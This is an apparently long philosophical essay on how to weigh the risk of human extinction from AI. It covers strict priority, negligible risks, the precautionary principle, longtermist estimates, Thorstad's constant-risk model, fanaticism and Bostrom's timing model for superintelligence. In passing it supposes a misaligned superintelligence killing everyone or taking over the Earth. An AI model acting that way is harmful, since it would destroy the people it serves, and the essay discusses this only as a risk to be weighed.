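In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) base the prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 8% risk, and nobody bears a 15% risk, so both shots are permissible. Huemer answers this kind of defence with the example of a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A rule that limits each person's risk to 10% forbids the shot and allows the destruction of the city.

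This defence can't support a survival rule, even if it works for skiers. Extinction would kill everyone whichever AI project caused it, so each person bears the risk from both projects, which is 1.8%.

Another possible reply is to apply the limit to the combined risk from everything people do. Once the first AI project has gone ahead, the second becomes impermissible. Huemer thinks this leads to absurd results in criminal justice, where a jury might need stronger proof of guilt because of what other juries had decided. His objection is weaker when applied to extinction, because humanity can die out only once and it seems reasonable to ask how much risk other countries have already taken before adding more. But the sudden change at the limit is still hard to defend, since great benefits could justify the projects at a total risk of 0.99% but nothing could at 1.01%.

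It is also unclear why the limit should be 1% instead of 2%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) derives a limit from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's simplest cases, the safe option dominates once the other has at least a 50% chance of breaking an absolute duty. This limit isn't arbitrary, but it is too high for anyone who wants to put survival first, because a government could run a 40% risk of killing everyone and stay within it.

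### Ignoring small risks

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations if they borrow more from decision theory. The paper first addresses the problem that such theories can permit too much. If strict priority is modeled in the obvious way, by making extinction infinitely bad, then a policy with a 20% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as one with a 1% chance, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The theory therefore permits both.

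Lee-Stronach solves this by giving every outcome at least two numbers. Extinction might score −1 on the first and survival 0, while the second measures everything else. The first number's expected value is −0.2 for the riskier policy and −0.01 for the safer one, so the safer one ranks higher. The second number matters only if the policies tie on the first. This gives the strict rule a sound mathematical form but leaves it as extreme as before.

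If preventing a death has strict priority over preventing headaches, nobody may drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, because the drive could kill someone. Lee-Stronach therefore leaves an outcome out of the calculation if its probability is low enough. Lawyers call such a risk *de minimis*, too small to matter. The limit can vary with the stakes and the time available to decide.

Smith shows how ignoring small probabilities can go wrong, using the example of a pile of 10 million pills that look alike, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Someone wants to give a friend a pill for a headache and ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in 10 million. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome,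 all ten are ignored and giving the friend a pill looks perfectly safe. If each painkiller also counts separately, every possible outcome is ignored and there is nothing left to calculate. An official could ignore a 10% risk of extinction in the same way, by listing a million ways it might happen, each with a probability of one in 10 million.

Lee-Stronach ignores an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely outcome of the same act, so that the calculation always includes that most likely outcome. Smith objects that the answer still depends on how finely people divide the other outcomes.

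A comparison of this kind can also deal with agglomeration, the problem of acts that are permissible separately but not together. Suppose people ignore any outcome less than 1% as likely as the most likely one. With one AI project, extinction has a probability of 0.9% and survival 99.1%. Extinction is about 0.91% as likely as survival, so they ignore it. With two such projects, the outcome in which only the first proves fatal is still about 0.91% as likely as the outcome in which neither does. The same is true of the second project, and both proving fatal is much less likely still. People can therefore ignore all three outcomes, and the two acts remain permissible together.

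This consistency has a serious drawback. With a hundred such projects, the chance that at least one causes extinction is about 60%. Yet if the outcomes are listed project by project, each fatal one is less than 1% as likely as the outcome in which no project causes extinction, so people could ignore them all. If they grouped the fatal outcomes together, they would reach the opposite verdict from the same probabilities.

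### Risk as abnormality

Smith's own solution distinguishes risk as probability from what he calls normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden loss of consciousness. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains one needs no special explanation, however large the pile. Smith uses abnormality to decide which outcomes people may ignore, and probability to weigh the rest. People may therefore ignore the risk of a fatal crash and drive to the pharmacy, but they may not hand over a pill from the pile.

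Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't get around this test. If something fairly normal could happen in several ways, at least one of those ways is just as normal, so that one stays in the calculation. Smith proves that the results stabilize once outcomes are described finely enough. The test also helps with agglomeration. If each of two projects would need an extraordinary explanation to go wrong, then so would the outcome that at least one of them goes wrong.

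Smith admits that the theory has a troubling consequence. It might let people ignore a highly probable outcome if that outcome is also highly abnormal. The theory doesn't require them to ignore such risks, and they could set a more demanding limit when the stakes are high, but Smith leaves the problem for another occasion. His main aim is to enrich decision theory, not to show that anything has strict priority or even to defend the idea against its critics. But he concludes that the critics haven't yet shown strict priority to be incoherent, and he seems to be right.

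His test separates extinction risks by how much explanation they would need if they happened. If a particle collider destroyed the Earth, physicists would need an extraordinary explanation. But if a company built a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align, and it killed everyone, many AI researchers would not be especially puzzled, so for them the risk is normal enough to count. Someone who expects capable AI to be benevolent would need much more explanation and might ignore the same risk. Under this test, people would disagree about what counts as normal rather than about probabilities, and that disagreement may be even harder to settle.

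### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known public rule that resembles strict priority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums it up as "better safe than sorry": people should take measures against a harm even if they are uncertain whether it will occur. The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, limits this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics have argued that nobody can turn the principle into a coherent rule for making decisions.

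In 2021 the philosophers Bartha and DesRoches answered them with lexical utilities. As Stefánsson describes their model, an outcome scores −1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and a separate scale measures ordinary costs and benefits. Under this model, people should choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and use ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. If the catastrophe is extinction, this is the strict rule stated above, and Stefánsson notes that it implies maxipok.

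Bartha and DesRoches defend lexical models partly on practical grounds, so they don't need to claim that catastrophe is infinitely worse than everything else. When people have to act but probabilities and values are too vague for a standard calculation, a lexical model can give a simple reason for precaution. It can also be accurate enough over the range of costs and risks that people face. In 2023, Bartha and Daniel Steel similarly argued that such an approximation may produce better results than a model that needs precise probabilities.

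Stefánsson accepts that the model may often work well in practice, but raises a trilemma for it. One part concerns harms that come in degrees. Suppose a government in a pandemic decides that a certain number of patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to one patient fewer than that, so the economic gain can justify avoiding it. If an unreliable expert then predicts one more patient, the chance that he is right means that no economic gain is large enough to justify avoiding the lockdown.

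This version of the problem may not apply to extinction, since humanity is either extinct or not, but a version about probabilities does. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, found no danger. Stefánsson agrees that running the collider was justified, but he thinks the critics' arguments should have raised the estimated risk by a tiny amount. Under the lexical model, even that increase would have been enough to forbid the experiment, whatever physicists might have learned from it.

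CERN could have called the risk *de minimis*, or small enough to ignore, but if the limit were precise, one more dissenting professor might have pushed the estimate over it. Stefánsson shows that a vague limit can lead to circular preferences. Suppose God offers a government a series of deals, each of which makes the country richer and adds one in a million to the risk of extinction. No single step seems large enough to make a negligible risk serious, so the government prefers each deal to the one before. After 10,000 steps, the added risk is 1%, which is clearly not negligible, and the government prefers the first deal to the last. The only other way to avoid a precise limit is to accept that at some point neither of two neighbouring deals is permissible, which leaves the government paralysed.

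### Why maximin is a different rule

People sometimes confuse strict priority with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, whereas strict priority ranks options first by how likely extinction is under each.

Maximin and strict priority differ greatly when extinction is possible under every option, and Bostrom argues that it always is. He mentions a physical change in empty space that could have started a billion years ago in a distant galaxy and could reach and destroy us at any moment. Since the worst case always includes extinction, maximin can only compare how good things would be before it happened. Suppose a government could spend everything on enjoyment now, raising the chance of extinction from 10% to 30% but making the last years delightful. Maximin favors this plan, while strict priority and almost any calculation of expected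 value would rule it out. Bostrom rejects maximin because it implies that we should all start partying "as if there were no tomorrow".

### When the risk is not remote

Lee-Stronach and Smith offer ways to ignore remote dangers, so that a strict priority doesn't stop people from driving or running a collider. But extinction from AI isn't remote on most estimates. Bostrom calls estimates of 10–20% for all existential catastrophes this century fairly typical among those who have examined the question. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, or about one in 260, is far above any sensible limit for ignoring a risk to everyone. Once the risk is too large to ignore, the strict rule applies in full again and would require abolishing civil liberties for one chance in a trillion of preventing extinction. A fixed limit of 1% on total risk would be no better, because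 a world facing a 10% risk already exceeds it.

People could try to ignore small differences in risk instead of small risks. Suppose a country has abolished a hundred liberties and reduced its estimate of extinction risk to 1%. Restoring each liberty would add 0.09 percentage points, and the country ignores any difference below 0.1 points. It restores the liberties one at a time, because each increase is small enough to ignore, and the risk reaches 10%. That is nine points higher than where it began, which is too large a difference to ignore, so it has to abolish them all again. The country goes in circles, as in Stefánsson's example.

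The practical defence by Bartha and DesRoches is stronger. If experts agree that a measure would reduce the danger considerably but can't agree by how much, and the loss of freedom is small and temporary, putting survival first gives a sensible answer without false precision. Some AI safety measures may well be like this. The inspectorate isn't, because the loss is permanent and the chance of survival rises by one percentage point. Founding it is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 1.1% of the future's value, and a strict rule ignores the size of the loss.

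Huemer prefers to drop strict priority and give every reason a finite weight. If a reason has weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when the probability that it applies is p. Survival can still have enormous weight, enough to justify serious sacrifices for a large reduction in risk. But a reduction of one in a trillion gets only a trillionth of that weight, and civil liberties can outweigh it.

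## Estimating how much a long future adds to the case

Even if preventing extinction has only finite weight, that weight can be large enough to exceed the weight of other goals almost every time. The law that abolishes all civil liberties saves 0.008 lives on average if we count only people alive today, but 10,000 if we also count 10<sup>16</sup> later lives. Someone who rejects strict priority might still vote for that law, depending on how long they expect the future to be and how much of it they think they may count.

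### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's arithmetic

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit says the difference between the two wars is "very much greater". With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. But the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. Parfit argues that the last 80 million deaths would also prevent nearly all of the history humanity could have.

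Bostrom's lowest estimate of what would be lost assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time, for a billion years, and that each lives for about a century:

10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years ÷ 100 years per life = 10<sup>16</sup> lives

One millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>. Lowering the risk of extinction by that much is therefore worth 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million.

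If people settle space and minds can run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure a 1% chance of being right. He then values lowering extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. His inputs multiply to 10<sup>30</sup>, which is ten billion times larger. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because either number exceeds any benefit a policy could bring to people alive now.

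The calculation depends on several assumptions about value, which Bostrom states openly:

- People's lives usually have significant positive value.
- Lives add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- Timing doesn't matter. A life a million years from now counts as much as one today.
- Unborn people count in full. A good life that someone's choices bring into existence is worth as much as an equally good life that already exists.

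Bostrom thinks these assumptions could be relaxed, but some changes would matter a lot. Suppose we discount the future by 0.1% a year. A billion years then count for as much as a thousand undiscounted years, 10<sup>16</sup> lives shrink to 10<sup>10</sup>, and reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred lives instead of a hundred million.

The assumption about unborn people is probably the most disputed, because counting only existing people removes almost all of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Karnofsky writes a debate between a utilitarian version of himself and a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian argues that if bad lives count against a future and good lives count for nothing, every possible person is a risk with no upside, and extinction starts to look desirable. The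 non-utilitarian has no good answer but feels tricked rather than convinced. Karnofsky sympathizes with both. If these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would spend a chunk of a billion dollars on it, but probably not most.

### From a large number to a priority

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already considered a much larger future. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10<sup>13</sup> possible lives. Still, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.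 He tells utilitarians that they can replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!"

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest defence of this way of thinking in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to begin about a hundred years from now. They compare what a society could achieve by spending $100 in different ways, using three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The table gives the average number of lives saved, or the equivalent.

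| $100 spent on | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets against malaria (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

An estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives corresponds to a million years on Earth with ten billion lives per century. On that estimate, only AI safety does better than bed nets, and the figures for AI safety have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. If the money were 4,000 times less effective than they assume, bed nets would do as much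 good per dollar.

Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss how to spend money and choose careers, which don't require violating anyone's rights. They deny that their view would justify atrocities, arguing that serious moral constraints may be close to absolute and that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. An official who cites strong longtermism to support the inspectorate still has to justify reading everyone's mail.

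### Whether survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test this with standard models of population. They grant that good lives add up whenever people live them, and that most lives will be in the far future. Even so, preventing extinction is the best way to increase the number of future lives only if two empirical premises are true:

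- Recovery. A catastrophe that doesn't cause extinction has only a temporary effect on population.
- Priority of saving lives. The most cost-effective way to increase the long-run population is to save lives.

None of the three models they examine supports both. Suppose half the population dies but farms and factories survive. In the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit population, each survivor has twice as much land and can afford more children. The population grows back, so Recovery holds. But permanently increasing the supply of resources, or preventing the destruction of farmland, also permanently increases the population, so saving lives has no special priority in this model.

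If social norms determine family size, the survivors have no more children than before, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can then afford more children, but they give up more pay for each hour they spend raising them. With the numbers Alexandrie and Eden choose, the long-run population loss is proportionally smaller than the initial one if fewer than about 13% of people die, and larger if more do.

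A war that destroys half of all capital and half the population leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged. Parents then have no economic reason to change the size of their families, so the population loss is permanent. Alexandrie adds in a later summary that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if natural resources are lost in the same proportion.

If the 99% war left the population at 1% of its normal level forever, Parfit's judgement would no longer hold. That war would destroy 99% of all future lives, and the total war would destroy only 1% more. The biggest difference would then be between peace and the 99% war, as most people think.

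Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster destroys by the percentage of present lives it destroys. This ratio is 1 both for extinction and for the war that halves population and capital. They assume that governments already spread their money so that an extra dollar does equal good for people alive today, whichever disaster it helps to prevent. Under this assumption, a longtermist donor can compare policies by the ratio alone, and has no reason to prefer preventing extinction to preventing the war.

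Alexandrie and Eden also describe an alternative to preventing disasters, which is to save a life with bed nets (about $5,000) and add one person's share of the world's capital (about $40,000). If the Barro-Becker model held forever and we expected 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, each $100 spent on this combination would add 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemics, but only about a quarter of their estimate for AI safety, which Alexandrie and Eden don't include in the comparison.

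They warn against taking the figure literally, and today's fertility patterns seem unlikely to last for a million years. If 80 million survivors grew in number by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. Alexandrie and Eden note that AI could also bring back Malthusian limits if machines and capital multiplied until they ran short of energy or land. Their argument means the Recovery assumption needs defending. It doesn't make extinction any less bad, so it is more useful for choosing between causes than for deciding whether to found the inspectorate.

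### Thorstad's model

Ben Millwood points out that preventing extinction this century may only postpone it. This challenges Bostrom's arithmetic more directly, because Bostrom assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will live out the whole billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what prevention is worth if later centuries are dangerous too.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it. Let V be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. It then has one century's worth of value, and faces a future just like the one it faced before:

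V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r

If a policy removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, humanity is certain to get v + V. The gain is exactly v, whatever the risk was.

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Value with no risk this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 5v | v |
| 1% | 99v | 100v | v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1,000v | v |

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, there is a lot of risk to remove, but humanity probably won't last long afterwards. Humanity can expect a long future if the risk is 0.1%, but then there is hardly any risk to remove. If we keep Bostrom's population of a billion and assume a 20% risk per century, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 50 lives, compared with a hundred million in his own calculation.

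In Thorstad's model, lowering this century's extinction risk by one percentage point is worth v, the value of one century of human existence, if the risk in every century is 1%, but only 0.05v if it is 20%. Many people assume the opposite, that reducing the risk is more valuable when the risk is high. Constant risk works like a discount rate. Distant centuries count for less because humanity may never reach them, even if people who live later matter just as much.

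Thorstad tries several ways to restore the enormous numbers. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5v. If value grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the same cut is worth 60.5v. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths of v if value stays constant. These gains are large, but far below the value of 10<sup>7</sup> centuries. His result would fail if value grew by at least 25% per century forever, because the sum would then be infinite. He finds endless exponential growth implausible and is probably right, though an optimist would challenge him on this.

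The model's break-even loss of 1.1% assumed that the inspectorate lowers the risk only once. If the risk is 10% in every century, and the inspectorate keeps it at 9% for as long as it exists, the future is worth 9v without the inspectorate and about 10.1v with it. The break-even loss is then 11%, so a permanent loss of 5% would be acceptable, which weakens the case against the inspectorate.

### The time of perils

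The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a dangerous period, called the "time of perils", after they invent powerful technology, and that those that learn to control it become safe. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. The future is then worth 0.8 × (v + 999v) = 800v. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000v, a gain of 200v.

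Thorstad accepts the calculation, but shows that a long future adds much to the case only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
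| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

He compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The time of perils supports temporary sacrifices much better than permanent ones. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% afterwards, and an inspectorate that closes after a hundred years lowers the 10% to 9%. That adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 1,000v. The gain is 10v, so the inspectorate would be worth having even if it made this century worthless. A permanent inspectorate would be worth having only if it reduced the future's value by less than about 1.1%, because there is little later risk for it to reduce. But perhaps only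 the inspectorate's permanent powers could bring the later risk down to 0.1%, and without them it would stay at 10%. The future would then be worth 910v with the inspectorate and 9v without it, so people should accept losing up to 99% of the future's value. This is the best argument for the inspectorate so far, and it depends on whether anything could make humanity that safe.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population, so caring about everyone instead of just their own citizens would give them at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Nobody has shown how this would reduce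 the risk 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%.

The economic argument is better. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people grow richer, they get less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

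Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop an AI that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, which many people in AI safety expect. According to *Charting the precipice*, this expectation rests on the assumptions that existential risk is high now, largely because of misaligned AI, that aligned AI is the main way to reduce it, and that aligned AI would keep it very low for a very long time. There are arguments for some of these assumptions. Building the first superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a superintelligence could also reduce most other risks, including those from synthetic biology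 and molecular nanotechnology, so delaying it might increase them.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a strong reason for doubt. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, and that superintelligence will make other dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI escapes control. An obedient AI could help someone start a plague. Aligned AI would therefore also have to defend against everything people could do with such systems, for centuries. Thorstad mentions a proposal for AI to put civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. This might work, but the entity would be a more powerful version of the inspectorate, and people would also have to judge its effect on liberty.

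Aligned AI could plausibly reduce the risk in later centuries a great deal, but no evidence favors a later risk of 0.1% over 1%. At 1%, removing this century's 20% risk is worth 20v, instead of the 200v it is worth at 0.1%.

### Fanaticism

A defender of the long future can reply that nobody has to be sure the risk will fall. If you think there is a 10% chance that it will fall from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or 20.9v. But you might also think there is a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will live safely for Bostrom's billion years. That possibility alone makes removing the risk worth 20,000v, so almost the whole estimate comes from something you think is 99% likely to be false.

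In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) describes fanatics as people who would give up any sure good for a tiny probability of a vastly greater one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

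They offer two defences. The first is that a society can change the risk by amounts that aren't tiny. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million. A donor who gives $10,000 might have a chance of only one in ten billion, so they admit that this defence is weaker for individuals. The inspectorate changes the risk by one in a hundred, so this part of its case isn't fanatical. But the case can also depend on a small probability of a very large future. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, far more than any more modest possibility adds.

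Their other defence comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Someone who can save a thousand lives for certain is repeatedly offered a gamble with a slightly lower chance of winning, say 1% lower in relative terms, but ten times as many lives. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After about 2,750 of them, the chance of winning is below one in a trillion, and anyone who accepted every exchange has to prefer that gamble to the thousand lives. The only way to avoid this is to refuse at some step, however many extra lives are on offer. That is rather like strict priority, because no benefit can then make up for a small loss of probability.

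Tarsney argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles: preferences shouldn't be cyclic, any outcome could be better or worse than it is, and a minimal version of the dominance principle holds. Anyone who completely rejects fanaticism would therefore have to give up at least one of these principles.

Accepting fanaticism may have worse implications than rejecting it. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that fanaticism, combined with other widely accepted assumptions, makes any chance of infinite value better than any guaranteed finite good. In practice, we would spend all our effort pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. Fanaticism could then work against survival. If an experiment would probably kill everyone but had one chance in a trillion of producing infinite happiness, a fanatic would have to run it, unless surviving offered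 a better chance of infinite happiness.

Some people try to avoid fanaticism by setting an upper limit on value, which outcomes can approach but never reach. This may not make survival a lower priority. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains that if the world is very likely to be very good, such a theory ranks lowering the chance of extinction above improving every outcome. Suppose the limit is 100 and humanity can expect a future worth 99.9 if it survives. No improvement in freedom, justice or happiness can add more than 0.1, but lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about 1.

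Critics of fanaticism can still demand large sacrifices for survival. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that a theory can demand arbitrarily large sacrifices without being fanatical, if it demands them only when the reward is likely. That seems the right standard for a government. A government can take a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk very seriously without letting a 0.01% chance that humanity will fill the galaxy determine its policy on civil liberties.

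### When a huge weight acts like strict priority

Let F be the value of this century and all later ones if humanity survives this one, with one century's value as the unit. A measure that adds q to the probability of survival is worth qF. If it harms only people living this century, and their lives are still no worse than no life at all, the harm can't exceed 1. So whenever qF is greater than 1, someone who weighs the expected gain against the harm will accept any such harm, just as someone who gives survival strict priority would.

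| Expected future | F | Gain in survival that justifies any loss confined to this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk in every century | 5 | 20 percentage points |
| 1% risk in every century | 100 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.1% risk in every later century | 1,000 | 0.1 percentage points |
| A billion years with no later risk | 10 million | 0.00001 percentage points |

In the bottom row, the gain is too small to measure, so the two positions lead to the same recommendations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would require reducing existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments can't use it to guide their catastrophe policy.

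The two positions separate again if a measure permanently removes a share of the future's value, because the break-even loss doesn't depend on F.

Giving weight to the long future may differ from giving strict priority to survival in ordinary decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal view, in which effects on the far future determine the best option in a small set of decisions at present levels of spending, from an expansive view, in which they do so in nearly all decisions, even after large investments. They think the standard arguments establish only the minimal view, but they reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible. Under the minimal view, a government can still choose between schools and roads for the sake of education and transport, whereas under the expansive view it would have to choose by the effects on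 the far future, much as strict priority would make it choose by the effects on survival.

A minister who says survival has enormous but finite weight should be able to name evidence that would change the recommendation. Learning that the risk will stay at 20% in every century would reduce F from 10,000,000 to 5, and learning that a loss of liberty will be permanent could reverse the decision. If no evidence would change the recommendation, the minister is applying the strict rule.

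## Weighing the interests of people alive today

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who already exist. Someone who holds this view doesn't count it as a loss that extinction would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> later lives. The deaths of eight billion people still count, but they will all die anyway unless something changes. If they have 40 years left on average, extinction tomorrow would destroy 320 billion years of life. A technology that greatly lengthened everyone's life could add far more than that, so someone who cares only about people alive today might accept a considerable risk of extinction to get it.

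*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this argument in detail. The paper shocked some readers because Bostrom's earlier calculations counted everyone who might ever live and put safety far ahead of speed. This one counts only people alive now and leaves future people for later work.

### The comparison with surgery

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He prefers to compare it to the choice facing a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation might kill them, but if it succeeds they gain many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is now, whether a more skilful surgeon may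 become available, and how long the patient can wait.

The disease in this comparison stands for ordinary mortality, which is about 170,000 deaths a day. An aligned superintelligence might prevent these deaths by developing treatments for aging and illness.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

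(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the 1,400 years would become 60 and the threshold would fall to about 33%.

The figure of 97% depends on counting the last year of a 1,400-year life as much as the next one. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, using a discount rate of 3% a year, and people for whom extra years have diminishing returns. Ten more years may matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390 left. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Following estimates from health economics, he assumes that doubling the amount of life multiplies its value by about 1.67. His formulas give these thresholds:

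| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Other assumptions | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Every year counts equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 72% |
| 1,400 years | As above, with diminishing returns | 61% |
| 60 years | Every year counts equally | 33% |
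| 60 years | 3% discount rate | 15% |

Discounting alone cuts the threshold by more than half. But even a 15% threshold is above the median answers in the surveys of AI researchers, so on these assumptions most of those researchers should prefer launching now to never launching, although they could also wait.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, while people go on dying. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before launch (m₀ = 1/40), and about 0.07% afterwards (m₁ = 1/1,400). The chance that launching kills everyone falls by a fixed fraction g every year. With r = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy is highest if launch takes place as soon as the risk is no higher than

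(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table gives the best waiting time for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 1.7 years |
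| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 21.3 years | 10.2 years | 2.0 years |
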